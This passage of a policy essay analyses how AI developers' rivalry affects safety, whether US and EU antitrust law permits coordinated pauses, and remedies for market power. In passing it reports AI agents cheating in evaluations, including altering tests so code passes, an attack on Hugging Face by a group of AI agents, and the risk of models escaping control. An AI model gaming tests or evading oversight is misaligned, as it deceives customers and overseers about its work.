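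That June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. According to Felstead, the company argued that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation it wanted. These statements closely match the collective-action account, but a company that wants to go faster anyway also has good reason to blame its rivals.

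The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient. That may be true, so the number of days is a poor measure of care without a record of what the testers checked.

Anthropic held Mythos back from general release despite competition, which is evidence against the view that rivalry makes developers less careful. The delay was expensive, but Anthropic may have been willing to accept it because it was far enough ahead. In the race model, the leader's safety also rises with its lead.

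Some employees thought their companies were moving too fast. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. Digital Market Reports wrote that by early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Insiders know things outsiders can't see, but satisfied insiders rarely make news. A company may also become less cautious after its most cautious people resign.

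Outside evaluators gained more access that autumn. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would work inside the company with access much like an employee's. About a month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Both companies can redact some of what the evaluators publish. OpenAI may have been matching its rival, which would be an example of competition improving safety. But technology leaders had signed a voluntary AI accord at the White House in late September, and news of the FTC investigation broke the next day, so both companies also had political reasons to give outsiders access.

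In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. A coding agent might alter a test instead of fixing the fault the test found.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
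| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All five models were sold in the same competitive market, so rivalry doesn't push every developer to the same level of care. Two Google models had very different results, which the number of rivals can't explain. The models' age, price or training is a more likely cause. The low rates for OpenAI and Anthropic are consistent with business customers rewarding reliable agents, but those companies may just be better at training.

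None of this evidence shows whether competition made developers more or less careful. Over the same two years, models became more capable, governments threatened new rules and public attention to the dangers grew, so a developer might have shortened its tests, changed its promises or invited in evaluators even without competitors. All the leading developers also faced strong rivals throughout, so there is no monopolist to compare them with.

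### Visible dangers and hidden ones

Rivalry makes both delay and visible failures more expensive, because customers may go elsewhere while a developer tests or after its product fails. In an invented example, suppose an extra month of testing would catch a serious flaw. The delay would cost a developer with rivals $300 million in lost sales, but would cost a monopolist only $50 million, since most of its customers would wait. Suppose also that each developer tests only if testing avoids a loss larger than the cost of delay.

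| Who suffers from the flaw | Loss avoided by a developer with rivals | Loss avoided by a monopolist | Who tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers, who notice it | $400 million | $20 million | The developer with rivals |
| Outsiders, with no legal liability | $0 | $0 | Neither |
| Outsiders, with $100 million in liability | $100 million | $100 million | The monopolist |

Agents that cheat belong mostly in the first row, because the customer pays for work the agent hasn't done properly. Weak safeguards against misuse and internal models that escape their developer's control belong in the other two rows. In those cases competition raises the cost of testing, and customers do little to offset it. Liability of more than $300 million would make both developers test, so a competitive market may need stronger penalties than a monopoly to get the same precautions.

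Independent tests can help customers put pressure on suppliers by revealing flaws that customers would otherwise miss. They do less to protect outsiders, because the buyer isn't the one who gets hurt. An authority could check how much pressure customers exert by asking suppliers for sales figures from the months before and after a serious safety failure. If few customers left, they may not have cared, or they may have found it too hard to switch.

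## May rival developers agree on safety measures, or agree to slow down?

Several developers say they would take more care if their rivals did too. They could agree to do so, but agreements between competitors face closer antitrust scrutiny than almost anything else companies do. Developers can do most joint safety work within US and EU antitrust law. An agreement to slow down carries much more legal risk, and no court has yet decided whether AI developers may make one.

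### What counts as an agreement?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements, not decisions a firm makes alone. If Anthropic delays a dangerous model and OpenAI then delays its own for the same reason, neither has broken section 1. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs cannot start a case based on similar behaviour alone and must allege facts that suggest an agreement.

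An agreement does not have to be written or secret. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same demands to eight film distributors in a letter that named all eight. The distributors went along, and the Supreme Court accepted that they had conspired, because each knew the plan would work only if the others joined. A public call for a slowdown could produce an agreement in much the same way, since a developer that slowed down alone would lose customers.

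An offer to coordinate with a rival can lead to an antitrust case even if the rival doesn't accept it. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used an investor call to tell its main rival how their price war could end.

US courts let rivals lobby the government together, even for a law that would restrict competition. Developers may therefore jointly urge Congress to impose a pause that they might not be allowed to agree on among themselves.

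### Two tests in US courts

Courts apply the per se rule to agreements that fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, whatever the companies' reasons. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause might fall under this rule because it is formally a promise by competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

Developers could argue that the label does not apply, because customers could still buy as many tokens from today's models as they liked during a pause, and only improvement would slow. Courts have also been reluctant to apply the per se rule to unfamiliar kinds of agreement. They exempt sports leagues from it in many cases, because teams cannot sell a match without agreeing on rules. But the comparison with sport is weak, since developers already sell models without agreeing on a pace.

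Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which has three steps. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The developers can then show that it also helps competition. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit. For example, a six-month halt to all training would be hard to defend if an extra month of testing for the most dangerous models would achieve as much.

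### Why safety is an awkward defence

The most important precedent is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The justices did not need to decide whether the engineers were sincere, because Congress had chosen competition and a profession could not escape that choice by arguing that competition was unsafe in its field.

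The ruling leaves room for safety rules that make a market work better. If accidents put customers off, as in the previous section's example of two developers, a joint testing standard could bring those customers back, which a court can count as a benefit to competition. But if someone uses a model to start an epidemic, most of the victims will never have bought anything from the developer, and protecting them does not benefit competition. The safety defence is therefore weakest for the dangers that customers give developers the least reason to prevent.

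Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient because the possible harm from AI is so large and falls on so many outsiders. But a company's lawyers must advise it before any court has ruled that way. They must also consider customers, who can sue for three times their losses, and state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal officials approve the agreement.

### The EU test

Article 101(1) of the EU treaty names agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", and an agreed pause could limit all four. But EU law has no per se rule. In principle any agreement is lawful under Article 101(3) if the companies can prove that it:

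1. improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress;
2. gives consumers a fair share of the benefit;
3. contains no restriction that it does not need; and
4. leaves substantial competition in the market.

In 1999 the European Commission applied this exemption to an agreement in which most makers of washing machines sold in Europe stopped making or importing the least efficient models. The Commission estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of the better machines. Buyers also saved on electricity, and manufacturers still competed on price.

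The second condition would be harder for a pause to meet. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, benefits to society count only if the people who gain substantially overlap with the consumers in the market. Developers could argue that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so a large share of the people a pause protects are also customers. They would still need evidence that the pause made a disaster less likely, and that reduction in risk is much harder to measure than a washing machine's electricity use.

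Cooperation on safety can also make products worse. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million because German carmakers had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The US Justice Department brought a similar case in 1969, accusing carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls. AI developers can avoid this problem by agreeing on a minimum standard that each is free to exceed.

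### From published research to an agreed pause

The table ranks six kinds of cooperation by their likely risk under US law. The ranking is a judgement based on Felstead's analysis and older cases, and the details of an agreement could raise or lower its risk.

| Cooperation | What rivals share or promise | Risk | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing research | Findings that anyone can read | Very low | Including future prices or launch dates |
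| Sharing threat warnings | Attack methods and signs of abusive accounts | Low | Agreeing to refuse the same customers |
| Joint testing | Access to models, and the results | Low to moderate | Revealing unreleased products |
| Common standards | Minimum tests or safeguards | Moderate | Requirements that keep out newcomers |
| A shared auditor | Test results, and a duty to act on them | Moderate to high | An auditor who passes on rivals' plans |
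| An agreed pause | A halt to development or release | High | A long halt that covers every leading developer |

The law probably allows developers to warn one another about misuse. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law should not impede legitimate sharing of information about cyberattacks, and in 2015 Congress passed an antitrust exemption for such sharing. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the exemption was written for traditional cyberattacks and doesn't cover the newer risks from AI.

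Developers have therefore been cautious. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange some safety information through a non-profit, the Frontier Model Forum. Its director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that members had discussed how to spot distillation of their models, but not how to stop it. Members could tell one another which accounts and networks looked suspicious. It is safer for each to decide alone whether to ban the customer, because a joint decision could look like a boycott.

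In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the companies may have tested only public models because they feared regulators. Access to an unreleased model would let testers find dangers earlier, but it would also show a competitor what was coming and perhaps when. An outside testing team could reduce that risk by reporting only the dangers it finds.

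*Common standards.* Companies have long abused safety standards. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a fire-safety association's meeting with 230 new members, who voted to keep plastic pipes out of its model electrical code. The Supreme Court ruled for a plastics company that sued. An AI standard is easier to defend if independent experts help write it and small developers can afford to meet it. Anthropic could easily afford compliance costs of $50 million a year, for example, but a developer with $100 million in revenue would be unlikely to survive them.

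### Four ways to arrange a pause

The most detailed plan for a pause is *Coordinated pausing*, published by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in 2023. Under this plan, testers check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops working on it and on similar models. Other developers learn of the failure and also stop work on similar models. Researchers then study the danger and add precautions, and work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds.

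Suppose developer A's model fails a test of whether it can help someone design a pathogen, and developers B and C must also stop, even if their own models have not failed any test. This protects the public from another model with the same ability and removes A's fear that B and C will overtake it. But B and C would be withholding products because of a competitor's test result, which would worry an antitrust lawyer.

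Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses the legal risk of each:

- **Voluntary pausing.** Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure. The risk is low because nobody has agreed to anything.
- **A pausing agreement.** Developers sign a contract to have their models tested, tell one another about failures, and pause. A court could condemn this under the per se rule.
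- **A mutual auditor.** Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to stop. This is easier to defend if the tests are objective and leave the auditor no discretion. But each developer still promises to stop when a rival's model fails, much as the film distributors in *Interstate Circuit* were linked through one cinema chain.
- **Pausing requirements.** A law makes developers stop. Obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

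The second and third versions share what Felstead considers the central difficulty. A pause works only if developers commit to it, notify one another, check that everyone has stopped and punish anyone who hasn't, but these steps also prove that an agreement exists. Economists have long known that a price-fixing cartel needs much the same things, because its members are also tempted to cheat.

Suppose B could earn an extra $500 million by secretly continuing its work, and inspectors had a 50% chance of catching it. The penalty would have to exceed $1 billion to deter B. But a contract that imposed a penalty that large for releasing a product would be an antitrust plaintiff's best evidence. Removing the penalty would reduce the legal risk, but A would then have little reason to believe that B had stopped.

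The number of participants creates a similar tension. If only two of five leading developers paused, customers could turn to the other three, so a court would see little harm to competition, but those three could still build the dangerous model. A pause by all five would do the most for safety but carry the greatest legal risk.

OpenAI's charter raises the same issue on a smaller scale. OpenAI could stop competing with a careful rival without anyone's consent, but the rival would presumably have to agree to the help that OpenAI also promises in the charter.

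### From a request for comments to a request for a waiver

The legal uncertainty grew in December 2024, when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal. In February 2026 the agencies asked for public comments on new guidelines, and several groups, including the research organisation RAND, urged them to cover AI safety. The agencies were still working on the revision in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and there was no public sign of new guidelines by early December.

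Anthropic's June essay set demanding conditions for a verified pause. Several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same terms and be able to check on one another. The agreement would also have to specify what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also feared what a more capable version of the group of OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face might do within six to 12 months. His plan has three steps:

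1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wrote that "pacing" meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm that they were safe, not halting technical progress. He accepted that some of the second step was legally difficult and asked the US government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

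Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals the same day. Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

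Officials were less welcoming. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". On 15 September, Ferguson said he doubted the companies' sincerity. But two days later, Law360 reported that another senior US official thought enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

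On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a California federal court. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have if they were competing. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the US, and they seek an injunction and triple damages.

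The complaint cites no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew the law might forbid coordination, and that OpenAI's decision not to wait shows they went ahead anyway.

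The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies' safety fears are fake, and under *Professional Engineers* they do not have to. They also accept that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to leaving safety to private agreements between profit-making companies.

The suit has at least two weaknesses. Executives who endorse a general idea on social media have not necessarily agreed to do anything. Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work helps the plaintiffs more, but that work could have been joint testing, which is usually lawful. A court would ask whether anyone promised to delay a particular model or limit the compute used to train it.

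The plaintiffs must also show that the agreement harmed them, which requires evidence that models arrived later or improved less than they otherwise would have. If they could prove this, the damages might be very large. Suppose the slowdown made a subscription worth $1 a month less to 50 million people for a year. Their loss would be $600 million, which the court would triple to $1.8 billion, and any one of the four companies could have to pay the full amount.

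Public reports up to early December mention no ruling in the case. Even if a judge dismisses it, the complaint has shown companies that publicly asking for legal protection can produce evidence against them.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), the White House said on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

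These commitments appear to carry much less legal risk than a joint slowdown, because a company that hires an auditor can still develop and sell whatever it likes. But the president's signature does not exempt the companies from antitrust law. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that government officials had encouraged their scheme to support petrol prices, and the Supreme Court held that such encouragement was no defence unless a law authorised the scheme. The six companies should therefore avoid using the audits to learn one another's launch plans, especially if several of them choose the same auditor.

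The administration has not shown the same goodwill toward the waiver. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. A business's "moat" is whatever keeps its competitors out. The exemption is a much bigger request than Amodei's narrow waiver for conversations.

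### Is the safety argument a cover?

Some critics of the AI companies agree with the administration. Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but asks whether the industry should police itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing the race down.

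The suspicion is reasonable because a slowdown could be profitable even if it did nothing for safety. Suppose four developers each spend $20 billion a year on research because the others do. If all four agreed to spend a quarter less, each would save $5 billion a year without falling behind the others, and the leader would keep its lead for longer.

Developers would profit from a slowdown whether or not they were sincere about safety, so their profits are not evidence of their motives. How they used the time and money would be better evidence. An honest slowdown would begin after a specific danger appeared and end once developers had dealt with it. Developers would use the freed computing capacity for safety research, and newcomers could keep working on models that did not pose the danger.

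Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubts that AI developers could form a cartel like OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries that limits production to support prices. Hoffman argues that technology executives are too competitive and that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wants no part in a cartel. If Meta stayed out, it could win customers from any developers that slowed down, which would also make it harder for developers to agree to a pause.

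### Which legal route is best?

Developers could rely on current law, or the government could give them more protection. The options differ mainly in whether they would stop private lawsuits and whether they would allow a pause.

| Option | Protects against private suits? | Covers an agreed pause? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | No | No | Lawyers may block useful cooperation |
| Agency guidance | No | Only from federal enforcement | A new administration can withdraw it |
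| Review letters | No | Possibly, case by case | They often take months |
| Research joint ventures under the 1993 Act | Partly | Probably not | It requires a contract |
| Statutory exemption | Yes | Yes, if Congress says so | Companies may abuse it |
| Legal mandate | Yes | No agreement is needed | Congress must choose the limits |

One option is to leave the law unchanged. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That is probably true of everything in the first half of the risk table. Felstead also thinks courts would uphold most safety cooperation if challenged. The drawback is that some researchers never call a competitor because their own lawyers have not had time to approve it.

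Antitrust agencies can issue guidelines on which collaborations they consider lawful. Under their 2000 guidelines, they presumed that a research collaboration was lawful if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it. With five leading developers, that presumption would have covered a collaboration between two of them, but not one among three. Felstead therefore doubts that such a threshold would help the leading developers much. In new guidelines, the agencies could instead describe practices they consider lawful, such as sharing test methods but not launch dates. These guidelines would not bind private plaintiffs or the states.

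A company can ask the Justice Department for a review letter saying whether it would object to a plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Just Security warns that the process often takes months. But the agencies can move faster. In March 2020 they promised to answer questions about companies' joint work on the pandemic within seven days.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. If companies notify the government, any damages are also limited to the actual loss. In the example of the 50 million subscribers, they would owe $600 million instead of $1.8 billion. Joint testing should qualify, but a pause probably would not, because the law excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product. Felstead suggests amending the law to allow pauses that are short, transparent and tied to a specific danger.

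Four members of Congress, two from each party, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July 2026. It would exempt developers from antitrust law when they share information about six kinds of risk or jointly delay a model because of those risks. They include help with biological weapons, theft of models by China and three other countries, and AI that people can no longer oversee or switch off.

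Under the bill, companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to reduce one of the listed risks. They would also have to tell the Justice Department before a joint delay, and the department could ask a court to stop them. A Just Security article describes abuse as highly unlikely with these safeguards, though its writers helped to shape the bill. The word "only" may cause the most trouble in practice, because a leading developer nearly always gains commercially when its rivals slow down.

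The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about this choice in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. One recalled that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Another feared that if officials could excuse harm to competition on safety grounds, they would soon have to weigh many other social goals, which they are not trained to do. At least one was willing to consider an exemption, and another wanted regulation instead. The Chamber is a business lobby and published the answers without names, so the panel is better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of how common each view is.

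The panel's preference for guidance suits joint testing and threat warnings, where the law is already fairly permissive and companies mainly need reassurance. Guidance is much less useful for a pause. No careful lawyer would let a company rely on it to halt its most valuable product, because customers could still sue, so a pause, if one is ever necessary, needs a law.

Congress could also order developers to stop when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. It also answers Karpf's objection, because elected officials would choose the limits instead of the companies that profit from them. Amodei has moved toward legislation too. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that his follow-up essay proposes principles for legislation, including outside testing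 and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

A mandate would require lawmakers to define the danger well enough for a court to enforce the limit, and the definition could be out of date within months. Established developers would also lobby over the details. A US law would not stop a developer in China, so the third step of Amodei's plan, an understanding between governments, would still be necessary.

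## Which remedies protect competition without weakening safety?

Remedies for market power can give customers more developers to choose from. Safety law can't do this, although it can require developers to take precautions. But several of the remedies work by widening access to compute or models, which may make misuse easier. The safety effects in the table are judgements, because authorities have not yet tried most of these remedies on model developers.

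| Remedy | Source of market power | How authorities would enforce it | Likely effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a deal or attaching conditions | Control over a rival, or over a supplier that rivals need | Merger review, with a monitor to check conditions | Keeps an independent alternative, but may deny a weak developer money for security |
| Banning exclusivity | Contracts that tie up compute or distribution | Reading contracts and voiding terms | One failure cuts off fewer customers, but more companies hold the model |
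| Portability and common interfaces | Switching costs | Technical standards, tests and fines | Customers can leave an unsafe supplier, but banned users can also move on |
| Equal access to compute | Control of scarce chips and cloud capacity | Published terms, audits and complaints | More developers to supervise, though clouds can vet them |
| Equal access to models | Control of a model that other firms build on | As for compute, plus rulings on who may be refused | May spread a dangerous capability |
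| Separating clouds from models | Vertical integration | Forced sale of one business | Removes a conflict of interest, but may leave a developer less money for safeguards |
| Public compute | High fixed costs and dependence on a few clouds | Public budgets and rules for allocating time | Supports outside testing, if officials vet users |
| Utility regulation | Natural monopoly | A regulator sets prices and quality | Ends the race, but everyone depends on one supplier |

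### Changing contracts and interfaces

Merger conditions, bans on exclusivity and portability rules leave each developer in charge of its own model, so its safeguards stay in place. They still create some security risks. A developer that runs its model on three clouds instead of one has to protect the parameters in three places. If the parameters have a 1% chance a year of being stolen from each cloud, the annual chance of a theft rises from 1% to about 3%. But an outage or a dispute at one cloud no longer cuts off every customer. An authority that bans exclusivity could let the developer require the same security standard at every cloud.

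Portability helps safety most after a visible failure, when customers want to switch suppliers. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, compare portability to the rule that lets people keep their phone number when they change provider. They also suggest a common API, so that an application built on one developer's model could send its requests to another's. A common API would also help banned users switch, unless suppliers warned one another about abusive accounts.

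Federated learning, another of their ideas, is riskier. Competing firms would train one shared model while each kept its own data, so the firm with the most users would no longer have the best-trained model. But the firms would also share that model's weaknesses, and an intruder who corrupted one firm's data could harm them all.

### Sharing compute is safer than sharing models

Narechania and Sitaraman want rules set in advance because US courts have narrowed the antitrust claims a developer could bring when a supplier squeezes its margins. Suppose a cloud provider charges rival developers $8 for the compute behind each unit of output, and sells its own model's output for $7. A rival that matches the price loses at least $1 on every unit, however good its model. In *linkLine* (2009), internet providers that bought wholesale lines from AT&T made a similar complaint against it. The Supreme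 Court rejected their claim because AT&T had no duty to deal with them.

A rival could also argue that compute is an "essential facility". It would have to show that a monopolist controls the facility, that competitors cannot reasonably duplicate it, that the monopolist refused access, and that granting access was feasible. The Supreme Court has never endorsed this doctrine, and in *Trinko* (2004) it warned that forced sharing may discourage companies from investing in such facilities.

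Under Narechania and Sitaraman's equal-access rules, a cloud provider would publish its prices, serve all customers on the same terms and treat its own model team like any other customer. Similar rules could apply to chips while they are scarce, and to foundation models. In a market with few suppliers, however, published prices leave each supplier with little to gain from offering a discount, because rivals can see it and match it at once.

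A customer who rents 10,000 chips still has to train a model, and the cloud provider can check the customer's identity before training starts, whereas a customer with access to a finished model can use its abilities immediately. If an equal-access rule had covered Claude Mythos in April 2026, Anthropic might have had to choose between selling it to everyone and withholding it even from the people repairing Linux.

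A security exception would solve that problem but could become an excuse to refuse rivals. A workable rule would let a developer turn away customers who fail published security checks, provided it applied the same checks to its partners and an outside body heard appeals. The rule should cover only API access, because a developer cannot take back its model's parameters once it has handed them over.

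### Separate clouds and public ones

The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred US railroads from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, to stop them favouring their own shipments. Narechania and Sitaraman would apply the same principle to AI by separating cloud computing from models and applications. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would have to choose between running a cloud and developing models. This is easier to enforce than an equal-access rule, because officials only have to check ownership, not compare the terms that thousands of customers receive. But an ownership rule would miss contracts that give a cloud provider similar influence, so it would have to cover partnerships too.

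Separation could also destroy useful competition. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, note that Google challenged Nvidia by expanding into chips. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that integrating chips with clouds may be beneficial, and would leave the two together for now.

The effect on safety could be good or bad. A cloud provider with no model of its own would be more trustworthy as an inspector of its customers' training runs, because it could not use what it learned to compete with them. But a developer cut off from Google's advertising profits would have less to spend on safeguards and more need to launch quickly.

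Governments can also build computing capacity themselves. Narechania and Sitaraman favour a publicly run cloud that competes with private ones, and warn that buying time from the largest providers instead would entrench them. They also suggest a research cloud owned jointly by universities, non-profits and government. Goldstein and Salib doubt that state-funded developers would succeed, because newcomers already attract heavy private investment and skilled staff are scarce.

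A public compute programme with $1 billion a year could not sustain a frontier developer, because Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in a single quarter of 2026. The programme could pay for a great deal of independent safety testing, so public compute on that scale is better safety policy than competition policy.

### Could a regulator run AI like a utility?

Governments often accept a natural monopoly and control its prices, as many do with electricity networks. A regulator typically allows the company to collect

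running costs + depreciation + (allowed return × capital invested).

Suppose a regulator lets an AI monopolist recover its costs and earn an 8% return on its investment. The company has invested $50 billion in data centres that are expected to last five years, and its running costs are $21 billion a year. Each year it can collect $21 billion for running costs, $10 billion for depreciation and $4 billion as its return. That comes to $35 billion, or $3.50 for each of 10 billion units. If the chips become obsolete after three years, depreciation rises to $16.7 billion a year and the price should be about $4.17. A regulator that assumed five years would therefore set the price 16% too low.

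Goldstein and Salib think the deeper problem is that not even the leading researchers can forecast how AI will develop. Progress depends on many companies making large bets, most of which will fail, and a regulator with one approved supplier would allow very few of them. They think the duplicated spending is justified.

Goldstein and Salib also reject the premise that AI is a natural monopoly. Followers can train a nearly equal model cheaply within months, and user data matters less now that developers improve models largely by training them on problems with checkable answers. They cite Epoch AI's estimate that training costs halve every eight months, and argue that railroads would not have been much of a monopoly if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast. They add that some market power may be useful, drawing on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. In this view,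 innovation is fastest when firms face enough competition to need new ideas but not so much that they can't profit from them. A market with a few leaders and low-cost followers may be close to that point, so the best remedy for market power in models might be "nothing, at least for now".

Their case against price control is convincing while market leaders change so often. Their figures are weaker, because they compare OpenAI's 2025 revenue of over $13 billion with a training cost of about $1 billion, and the final training run is a small part of what a developer spends on research. They also deliberately leave out chips and cloud computing, where Narechania and Sitaraman have their strongest evidence. Most of the rules that Narechania and Sitaraman propose could bind several competing suppliers at once, so an argument against licensed monopoly answers only part of their plan. Critics treat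 DeepSeek's model as leading evidence against the proposal, but Sitaraman restated it in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* after the model's launch.

A utility regulator could let a monopolist recover the cost of safety tests through its prices, just as an electricity network recovers the cost of maintenance. The monopolist would also have no rival to race against. But its customers could not switch to another supplier after a failure, and whoever controlled the company or its regulator would control the technology.

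Korinek and Vipra proposed in 2023 that antitrust authorities keep the market open to challengers and stop a monopoly in models from spreading to applications. Other regulators would set minimum standards for the most capable models, including safety standards.

### When safety rules favour large developers

Minimum standards can reduce the number of suppliers. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $20 million a year for tests, audits and records. A developer with $200 million in revenue spends 10% of it on compliance, while one with $20 billion spends 0.1%. If both had a profit margin of 12% before the law, the small developer's margin falls to 2% and the large one's to 11.9%. Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge this problem in a footnote to their suggestion that cloud or model providers could screen their users.

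The EU's AI Act addresses this by placing developers in tiers. All developers of general-purpose models have basic duties, such as adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer can contest this presumption, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

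The compute threshold exempts developers of small models, but a small developer can train a model large enough to cross it. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁵ calculations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. The developer with $200 million in revenue could afford that, and would then face the same duties as its giant rival.

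The threshold also becomes outdated as training grows more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, in line with the estimate for training costs, matching a model that took 10²⁵ calculations to train would take an eighth as many two years later. The newer model would fall below the threshold despite having the same abilities, unless the Commission added it.

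A revenue threshold protects small firms more directly. California's frontier AI law of 2025 imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But a model that can help design a pathogen is just as dangerous when a small company makes it. A firm near the threshold also has a reason to stop growing. With the compliance cost above, growing from $495 million to $505 million would add $10 million in revenue and $20 million in costs.

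Governments can avoid much of this by applying the same standard to every model with a dangerous ability and making that standard cheaper to meet. If a public institute provided $15 million worth of tests a year for free, the small developer's compliance cost would fall from 10% of revenue to 2.5%.

Fines can weigh more on small firms too. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). For a company with a turnover of €200 million, the maximum is €15 million, or 7.5% of turnover.

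A common legal minimum has drawbacks, but it eases the collective-action problem between rivals because none can win sales by skipping tests that the law requires of everyone. It also binds companies that never signed the voluntary White House Accord.

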